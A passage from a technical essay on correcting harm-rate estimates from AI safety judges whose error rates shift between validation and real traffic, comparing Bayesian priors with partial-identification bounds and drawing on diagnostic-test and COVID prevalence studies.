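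The power prior is easier to explain to someone who has to approve a budget, since each harmless validation label counts as about a sixth of a traffic label. But a fixed power doesn't limit how many traffic labels the validation set can count as. If the developers kept the power at 0.17 and expanded the validation set to 10,000 harmless items, these would count as 1,700 traffic labels, more than eight times the maximum under the shift model. Using the same power for both classes also implies a different tau for each. The shift model avoids both problems, and developers can compare its tau with differences they have seen between real settings.

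Reznik's analysis is still useful for deciding how much to discount old data. Keeping all the old data at a reduced weight predicts better than keeping an equivalent-sized subset at full weight, so developers shouldn't throw validation labels away. The exact weight isn't critical, but too much weight on the old data is worse than too little. With a large validation set, Reznik's formula implies that assuming tau is half its true size loses about two and a half times as much predictive accuracy as assuming it is twice its true size.

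*Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that the standard method of letting the data choose the power can never pool old and new data completely, even if they agree. *From priors to performance*, a review by Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), describes another option, which is to mix the prior from old data with a vague one, so that the vague part dominates if the new data conflict with the old. All such methods face a more basic difficulty with AI judges, because they rely on comparing old results with new ones, and unlabelled traffic provides only a flag rate to compare. The invented judge's flag rate of 5.35% is consistent with its validation figures if the harm rate is 3.6%.

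### When the prior has to move as well

The widened range for specificity includes the true value of 0.967, which is one standard deviation from 0.98 on the log-odds scale. The range for sensitivity, 0.877 to 0.981, does not include the true value of 0.717, which is four standard deviations from the center of the range on the same scale. The harm rate of 3.0% is still inside its range because it depends little on sensitivity. But developers who relied on this prior would think it very unlikely that the judge missed more than about 12% of harm, when it actually misses 28%.

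A symmetric range would need a tau of about 1.03 to include 0.717. If the developers used the same tau for specificity, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 5.4%. Half of the prior would still lie on sensitivities above 0.95, even though the validation set contained only plainly harmful items and real traffic is very unlikely to be easier.

The symmetric model assumes exchangeability, meaning that before seeing any results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher value in one setting than in another. Higgins and colleagues distinguish ordinary diversity between studies from bias due to how a study was done, and quote a warning that assuming systematic errors average out to zero "deserves extreme caution". An analyst therefore has reason to widen the prior on a judge's accuracy to account for diversity, but to shift it for a known bias in how developers chose the validation items.

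The antibody study by Einhauser and colleagues gives some idea of how far to move the prior. In the three tests where the calculation is possible, including the borderline samples lowered the log-odds of sensitivity by between 1.4 and 1.9. The log-odds of specificity fell by about 0.2 in two tests, and in the others specificity was too close to 100% for a reliable figure. These results are only a starting point, because part of the change came from errors in the reference standard and because testing blood samples differs from judging conversations. Lowering the invented judge's prior for sensitivity by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, while keeping tau at 0.5, would centre it on 0.81 with a range from 0.61 to 0.92, which includes the true value.

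Moving only that prior would make the estimated harm rate less accurate, raising it from 3.6% to 4.2%. Clear-cut harmless items also make measured specificity too high, and moving specificity down by 0.2 as well brings the estimate back to 3.7%. Developers who know how the set was built should therefore consider each class separately, because the direction of the shift can differ. In a set with too many near-misses and too many plainly harmful items, such as the enriched set, sensitivity should move down and specificity up.

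The shifts in sensitivity and specificity may also be correlated. Gelman and Carpenter note that the two usually move in opposite directions in diagnostic tests, but that differences in testing quality between sites move them in the same direction. AI judges could show either pattern, since a writing style that makes a judge flag less often lowers sensitivity and raises specificity, whereas harder cases in both classes lower both. Differences in J between models can fail to reveal the first pattern, as Fiedler's results showed. Gelman and Carpenter suggest that it may be better to put priors on a test's overall accuracy and on its trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

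For the invented judge, correlation between the shifts in sensitivity and specificity hardly affects the interval for the harm rate, because the sensitivity term is only about a tenth the size of the specificity term. Even a perfect correlation would change the interval's width by about 9%. If about 29% of traffic were harmful, the two terms would be equal. Shifts in the same direction could then cancel almost completely, and shifts in opposite directions would make the interval about 40% wider than independent shifts would.

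### Where a value for tau can come from

The best source for deciding how much to widen the prior is a set of repeated validations of the same judge, with labels from several products, languages or periods. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies this structure to judges that score text against different rubrics. Five human-scored examples are too few to calibrate the judge on one rubric, so the statistical model also learns from the other rubrics and estimates how much the rubrics vary. For judges of AI agents, each new agent should probably count as a new setting. According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rates can depend on the sequences of actions it reads, so they can't in general be carried over from one agent to another.

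Published benchmarks sometimes contain enough results for a rough estimate of tau, the between-setting standard deviation. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports how often safety classifiers wrongly flagged harmless requests under 16 sets of rules from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For Llama Guard 2, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 16%. If each figure comes from about 100 requests, as the rounding suggests, tau is roughly 0.9 on the log-odds scale. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the rates varied no more than chance would produce but averaged 48%, so a judge with a small tau can still be consistently inaccurate.

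A judge's accuracy varies more across narrow topics like these than across whole streams of traffic, which average over many topics. Test sets that developers built to be extreme are even less suitable for deciding how much to widen the prior. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the log-odds of a false flag from Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 4 between ordinary coding prompts and near-misses, but two random samples of traffic are unlikely to differ that much.

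Medical studies give a rough idea of how much to widen the prior. With the stronger priors, the between-study standard deviations for the antibody test were about 0.39 for sensitivity and 0.72 for specificity. *Risk prediction models for oral squamous cell carcinoma* combined seven studies of models that predict mouth cancer, and its variances imply standard deviations of about 0.48 and 0.91. These figures reflect differences between laboratories or between the models themselves, as well as differences in case mix.

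Murad and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.47 for sensitivity and 0.47 for specificity between the lowest and highest quarters of prevalence, which correspond to log-odds shifts of about 0.4 and 0.75 in size. These figures apply only to the part of the shift associated with prevalence, and only as averages over many tests. The analysis also excluded case–control studies, the medical design most like a validation set of clear-cut cases.

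Developers who lack direct evidence of how much a judge's accuracy varies could estimate it from a large collection of other validations. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014) used 14,886 medical meta-analyses to predict how much results would vary between studies in a new one (*Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*). Their data cover treatment effects, so developers would need a separate collection of AI judge validations.

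Expert judgement is the remaining option, and it works better if experts are asked about error rates instead of log-odds. Someone who knows the product may well have an opinion on whether a judge's specificity could drop from 0.98 in validation to 0.95 on the traffic, but few people have one on whether tau is 0.5. Gelman and Carpenter checked their stronger prior this way, by working out the range of sensitivities it implied.

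One could object that this replaces one unjustified number, zero, with another, because a few settings barely identify tau. The multiplier t in the prediction interval is 12.7 with three settings, 3.2 with five and 2.3 with ten, so three validation sets produce an interval too wide to use. Bayesian methods also have trouble with small samples. *Bayesian bivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic test studies with interpretable priors* (2015) cites a comparison of 13 vague priors for the variances, in which the results depended heavily on the choice of prior when the sample was small. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even with more studies, because an interval can have the right coverage on average without being reliable in each case.

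Tau is hard to estimate, as the objection says, but that is an even stronger objection to assuming tau is zero. A practical response is to show how the answer depends on tau. Gelman and Carpenter did this by varying the scale of their priors, which changed the ends of the prevalence interval but hardly changed the median. The table does the same for the invented judge, assuming unlimited validation labels and a prior that widens around a fixed center. Harm rates are again calculated with sensitivity fixed at 0.95, and negative values count as zero.

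| Tau | Range for sensitivity | Range for specificity | Range for harm rate | Ceiling for sensitivity (harmful traffic labels) | Ceiling for specificity (harmless traffic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 3.6% | none | none |
| 0.25 | 0.921–0.969 | 0.968–0.988 | 2.3%–4.4% | 337 | 816 |
| 0.5 | 0.877–0.981 | 0.948–0.992 | 0.2%–4.9% | 84 | 204 |
| 1 | 0.728–0.993 | 0.873–0.997 | 0%–5.3% | 21 | 51 |

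Developers can also report the value of tau at which a conclusion fails, so they don't have to defend a single choice. For the invented judge, the claim that at least 1% of traffic is harmful holds only if tau is below about 0.42, and the range includes zero if tau is above about 0.52. The medical figures for specificity exceed both thresholds, even before the factor of √2 for relying on a single validation set. Unless developers have evidence that their judge is more stable than those medical tests, they can't use its validation figures and flag rate to establish that the traffic contains any harm.

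## How much to widen bounds on judge accuracy

A prior requires a probability for every size of shift in the judge's error rates, and tau is hard to estimate from a handful of settings. Some developers will only want to say how far the error rates could have moved, not which values within those limits are more likely. The correction then gives the range of harm rates that fit both the data and the stated limits. Economists call this approach partial identification.

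Some limit on the widening is necessary. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if a language model's errors are completely unrestricted, its labels are consistent with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. For example, a judge might flag harmful and harmless items equally often, and its flag rate would then be the same at any harm rate. Assuming that the judge flags harmful items at least as often as harmless ones doesn't help, because the two rates could still be equal.

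### Which error rates give each end of the range

Suppose developers have lower and upper bounds on both sensitivity and specificity. If specificity is lower, more of the flags are false alarms and fewer come from harmful items. If sensitivity is higher, fewer harmful items are needed to produce those remaining flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore gives the lowest harm rate at the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity, and the highest harm rate at the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity. This holds as long as the flag rate is below the lowest sensitivity and above the lowest false-positive rate. If the lower bound on the harm rate is negative, it counts as zero.

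Chen and colleagues set only lower limits on sensitivity and specificity, so either can be as high as 1. In their example, three language models labelled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and 65.0% of the responses were toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of all the responses, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871. Using these values as lower limits puts the toxic share between 49.7% and 70.7%. The two weaker models gave wider ranges that didn't narrow this one. The example shows how the method works but doesn't test whether limits hold on new data, because the limits and the flag rates came from the same 1,000 responses.

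### A limit on the change in case mix

A limit on the error rates can come from a limit on how much the case mix changes. The judge's miss rate, like its sensitivity, is a weighted average over kinds of harmful item. Suppose the judge treats each kind the same way in both places, and no kind is more than G times commoner or rarer among the harmful items in the traffic than in the validation set. Each term in the average then changes by at most a factor of G, and so does the total:

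validation miss rate / G ≤ traffic miss rate ≤ validation miss rate × G

The same holds for the false-positive rate and the kinds of harmless item. Neither rate can go above 1.

For a weak judge, developers can get a tighter bound by applying the same argument to the harmful items it catches. If a judge misses half of the harmful items in validation and G is 2, the formula gives an upper bound of 100% for its miss rate on the traffic. But its catch rate can't fall below half of 50%, or 25%, so it misses at most 75%. This second limit is tighter when the validation miss rate is above 1 / (G + 1).

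The table applies the formula to the invented judge, which had a miss rate of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 in validation and flags 5.35% of the traffic.

| G | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.980 | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 0.925–0.967 | 0.970–0.987 | 2.5%–4.4% |
| 2 | 0.900–0.975 | 0.960–0.990 | 1.4%–4.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.875–0.980 | 0.950–0.992 | 0.4%–5.2% |
| 3 | 0.850–0.983 | 0.940–0.993 | 0%–5.6% |
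| 5 | 0.750–0.990 | 0.900–0.996 | 0%–6.6% |

As G increases, the lower end falls much faster than the upper end rises. It reaches zero when G times the false-positive rate equals the flag rate, which happens at a G of about 2.7. For a judge with the same validation results that flagged 20% of its traffic, the lower end wouldn't reach zero until G was almost 10. Developers can therefore quickly gauge how fragile a finding of harm is by dividing the flag rate by the validation false-positive rate.

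Statisticians use the same kind of limit when they apply results from one population to another. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (2021) uses it to apply a trial's results to a new location, and *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses it to extend results from people the police stopped to the whole population. The policing study calculates the worst case by giving the largest allowed weight to the least favourable cases and the smallest to nearly all the others. The same calculation would work for a judge that gives scores.

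Neither method supplies a value for the limit. The study of trials advises varying it widely and asking domain experts which values are realistic. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (2022) suggests, as a rule of thumb, measuring how much each observed feature has shifted, given the others, and using the largest shift or a high quantile. For a judge, the features could be language, topic and length. But developers don't know which conversations are harmful, so they can only measure these shifts over the traffic as a whole. Severity may also have shifted more than anything they can observe.

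The flag rate on the traffic can rule out values of G that are too small. The invented judge's false-positive rate was 9.2% on the enriched set, which is higher than its overall flag rate on the traffic, so G must be at least 1.7 for the harmless items.

Using a separate G for each class can also tighten the bounds. The enriched set contains all four severity levels, so a finite G describes how it differs from the traffic. Near-misses are 5.5 times rarer among harmless items in the traffic than in the set, but neither harmful level's share of the harmful items changes by more than a factor of 2.2. With a G of 5.5 for both classes, the harm rate could be between 0% and 27%. Using 2.2 for the harmful items lowers the upper bound to 5.8%.

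### Kinds of item that the validation set lacks

No finite G covers a kind of item that appears in the traffic but not in the validation set, because its validation share is zero and zero times any G is still zero. The invented judge is in this situation, because its developers validated it only on levels 1 and 4. At a G of 2, the range of 1.4% to 4.9% contains the true harm rate of 3.0%, but partly by luck. The judge's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.65, which is within the limit. Its miss rate rose by a factor of 5.7, far outside the limit, but the miss rate matters little at this harm rate.

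The range for the harm rate has to allow for any level of judge accuracy on the missing kinds. Suppose the developers somehow knew that these kinds make up two-thirds of the harmful items in the traffic and 7.2% of the harmless ones. The judge catches 95% of the remaining third of harmful items, so its overall sensitivity is at least 0.317, if it catches none of the missing kinds, and at most 0.983, if it catches all of them. By the same reasoning, its false-positive rate is between 1.9% and 9.1%. The harm rate could then be anywhere from 0% to about 11.7%. Even this range assumes that the judge's error rates on the familiar kinds are known exactly.

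Real judges can do very badly on kinds of items that a validation set might leave out. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Developers who validated one of these judges only on short runs would have had no reason to suspect this drop.

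The range is narrower if developers can tell which items are of kinds missing from validation, such as those in a language that validation didn't include. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that developers can then correct the covered part of the traffic as usual and allow the rest to be anywhere from all negative to all positive. The range is as wide as the uncovered share. In an example where 20% of the runs were uncovered, the range for the success rate was 44.5% to 64.5%, and the true rate was 52.5%. Extrapolating from the short runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

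If the invented judge's developers could recognise its uncovered items, which are 9% of the traffic, they could bound the harm rate between 1% and 10%. They could then label a random hundred of those items to estimate how much the uncovered items add to the overall harm rate, to within about 0.7 percentage points.

How much of the traffic counts as covered depends on how finely developers divide it. Almost nothing is covered if every distinct conversation is its own kind, but if the kinds are very broad, the judge's error rate within a kind can change and the argument for G fails. A simulation in the same paper sorted agent runs into 48 cells by length, task type and number of tool calls, and counted a cell as covered only if it had at least five labels of each class. With 600 labels, about 21% of the target runs were in covered cells. With 4,800 labels, about 80% were, so the range would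 still have been about 20 points wide.

Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because they may make the same mistakes. If three judges err independently, you can work out the success rate from their pattern of agreement, without any human labels. In another of the paper's examples, the judges' errors were dependent, and this method gave 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for as much dependence as the simulation contained gave a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. You can't tell from the judges' own labels how much dependence to allow, so that limit has to come from another source, such as human labels.

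### What to put the limit on

Economists used bounds like these early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when few people had been tested and the tests' accuracy was uncertain. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, assumed that positive results were always right, that between 60% and 90% of negative results were right, and that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested ones. Under these assumptions, by 6 April 2020 the virus had infected between 0.1% and 51.7% of people in Illinois, between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York, and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. Without the assumption about untested people, each range would have been more than 98 percentage points wide.

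Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, kept the first and last assumptions but replaced the one about negative results with a sensitivity between 0.70 and 0.95. For the same date, the upper end fell to 27.9% in Illinois and 26.3% in Italy. In New York, where many more tests were positive, it fell only to 58.3%.

Stoye's objection to the original assumption is sound. If up to 40% of negative results may be wrong, the upper bound on prevalence can't fall below 40%, even if nobody tests positive. And if 10% of tests are positive, the assumption implies a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, which is implausibly low. Limiting the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful would cause the same problem for an AI judge, because that limit already includes a guess about the harm rate. Assuming a stable calibration curve had a similar flaw.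 Limits on sensitivity and specificity are better.

Stoye also accounts for the spectrum effect, noting that a test's sensitivity may be lower in people without symptoms. The bounds allow sensitivity to vary between populations as long as it stays within set limits, so the limits have to be wide enough for all the populations involved.

### Limits inside a likelihood

If developers have a few human labels from the traffic, they can combine them with limits on the judge's accuracy. In *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (also titled *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*), Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) look for the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best explain both a small set labelled by humans and the judge and a much larger set labelled only by the judge. They consider only error rates within ranges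 that the developers chose in advance.

In tests with 50 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, this usually beat PPI++. But when the ranges were tight (a width setting of 0.05) and centred far from the truth, the error was at least as large as that of PPI++. Ranges with a setting of 0.15 performed better.

Shen and colleagues also took the ranges from one dataset and used them on another. A Llama model judged whether a smaller model had classified comments correctly. Its sensitivity was 0.948 on the source dataset of hate speech and 0.939 on the target dataset of toxic comments, and its false-positive rate was 0.063 on the first and 0.053 on the second. The method had the lowest error of the practical methods compared. But this was an easy case, since both rates moved by only about one percentage point, compared with 23 for the invented judge's sensitivity.

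The method can give a single estimate only because of the human labels. Without them, every harm rate between the bounds would fit the judge's labels equally well. At a harm rate of 3%, 50 random conversations would contain one or two harmful ones, so the estimate of the judge's sensitivity would depend largely on the assumed range.

### Sampling error comes on top

The ranges for the invented judge treat its validation error rates and flag rate as exact, so they reflect only the change in case mix. Developers have to widen them again to allow for sampling error.

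A simple method is to compute an interval for each of the three measured rates, then stretch the intervals for the two error rates by G. If each interval has a confidence level of 98.3%, all three contain the true rates at least 95% of the time. With 10,000 validation items of each class and 100,000 conversations, the harm rate is then between 0.5% and 5.3%. With 1,000 items of each class, it is between 0% and 5.8%. The order matters because G then multiplies the sampling error too. With 1,000 items, the upper confidence limit for the false-positive rate is about 3.3%, and doubling it gives more than the whole flag rate, so the lower bound on the harm rate is 0%.

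Chen and colleagues did something similar in the toxicity example. They replaced each measured rate with a lower confidence limit, which widened the range from 49.7%–70.7% to 46.8%–74.4%. They note that a full treatment would also need to use separate data for the limits and allow for error in the flag rates.

The bounds need to include sampling error when the validation set is small and positives are rare. Stoye left it out because the samples were so large that it would have made little difference. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, tested every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and false-positive rate against the data and kept those that fit. For antibody surveys in California, including the one in Santa Clara, prevalence could be anywhere from 0% to 2%. The range was 0.7% to 1.5% if the false-positive rate was really near its measured value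 of 0.5%. In New York, the range was 13% to 17%. The same uncertainty about false positives mattered much less there because many more people tested positive.

Toulis's calculations cover sampling error but not a spectrum effect, because they assume that the test had the same error rates in the survey as in validation. Toulis concedes that this may not hold. Stoye's calculations do allow for a spectrum effect, but they omit sampling error, and a judge's developers usually need to allow for both.

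### Choosing between bounds and a prior

For the invented judge, a prior with a tau of 0.5 puts 95% of its weight on odds within a factor of about 2.7 of the validation value, and bounds with a G of 2.7 give nearly the same limits for specificity. But the prior makes values near the centre likelier and leaves 5% of its weight outside those limits, while the bounds rule out everything outside and don't weight the values inside differently.

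A wrong bound is therefore dangerous, because the result may not reveal that the true error rate is outside the limits, and extra data can make the problem worse. Suppose the developers check enough flags to learn that 40% are correct, and keep a G of 2 for sensitivity. They would then calculate a harm rate between 2.2% and 2.4%, which excludes the true rate of 3.0%. With the much wider limits on sensitivity that allow for missing kinds, the same check would give a range of 2.2% to 6.8%.

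People may also read the middle of a range as the best estimate. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* simulated leaderboards and found that ranking systems by the midpoints of their ranges never gave the right order in 1,000 attempts. Ranking one system above another only when their ranges don't overlap never produced a false ranking, but it can leave many pairs undecided. In the invented judge example, the flag rate fell from 5.35% for the old model to 5.0% for the new one. With a G of 2, the new model's range is 1.1% to 4.5%. This overlaps the old model's range almost completely, so developers who used bounds would not have reported the false improvement.

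A prior can mislead by adding information that nobody has. If an analyst knows only that the false-positive rate is between 1% and 4%, two priors that both sound neutral give different harm rates. Giving every value in the range the same weight puts the median at 2.5%, where the harm rate is 3.1%. Giving equal ratios the same weight, so that 1% to 2% counts as much as 2% to 4%, puts the median at 2%, where the harm rate is 3.6%. Stoye mentions a compromise, robust Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst uses a set of priors and reports how much the answer varies.

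But a prior makes better use of what developers know than bounds do. If they correct ten topics separately and think the shifts are unrelated, a prior lets some of the shifts cancel, while bounds combine the worst case for all ten. Bounds also can't represent a fivefold change as possible but unlikely. A prior is better for developers with results from many earlier validations, but bounds are probably better for those with one validation set and a defensible limit on the shift.

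A wide range can still settle a question if every value in it leads to the same decision. Manski and Molinari calculated that at most 8.6% of infected people in Italy had died by 6 April, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases. Stoye's range for Italy's infection rate was still 0.3% to 16.9% by 24 April, but it implied a fatality rate of at least 0.26%, well above the flu-like rate of about 0.1% that some people were suggesting.

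Developers can check a decision directly by turning a limit on the harm rate into a limit on the flag rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this by substituting the harm-rate limit for the harm rate in the flag-rate equation. Suppose a model may be released only if less than 5% of its traffic is harmful. With the validation figures, the invented judge's flag rate would have to be below 6.65%, so the model passes easily at 5.35%. With a G of 2, the developers should use the lowest sensitivity and the lowest false-positive rate, because that combination allows the most harm at a given flag rate. The limit is then 5.45%, and the model barely passes. It fails once they add sampling error, even with 10,000 validation items of each class. If the limit on harm were 10%, the model would pass with sampling error included, but not if the developers also had to allow for the kinds of item missing from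 the validation set.
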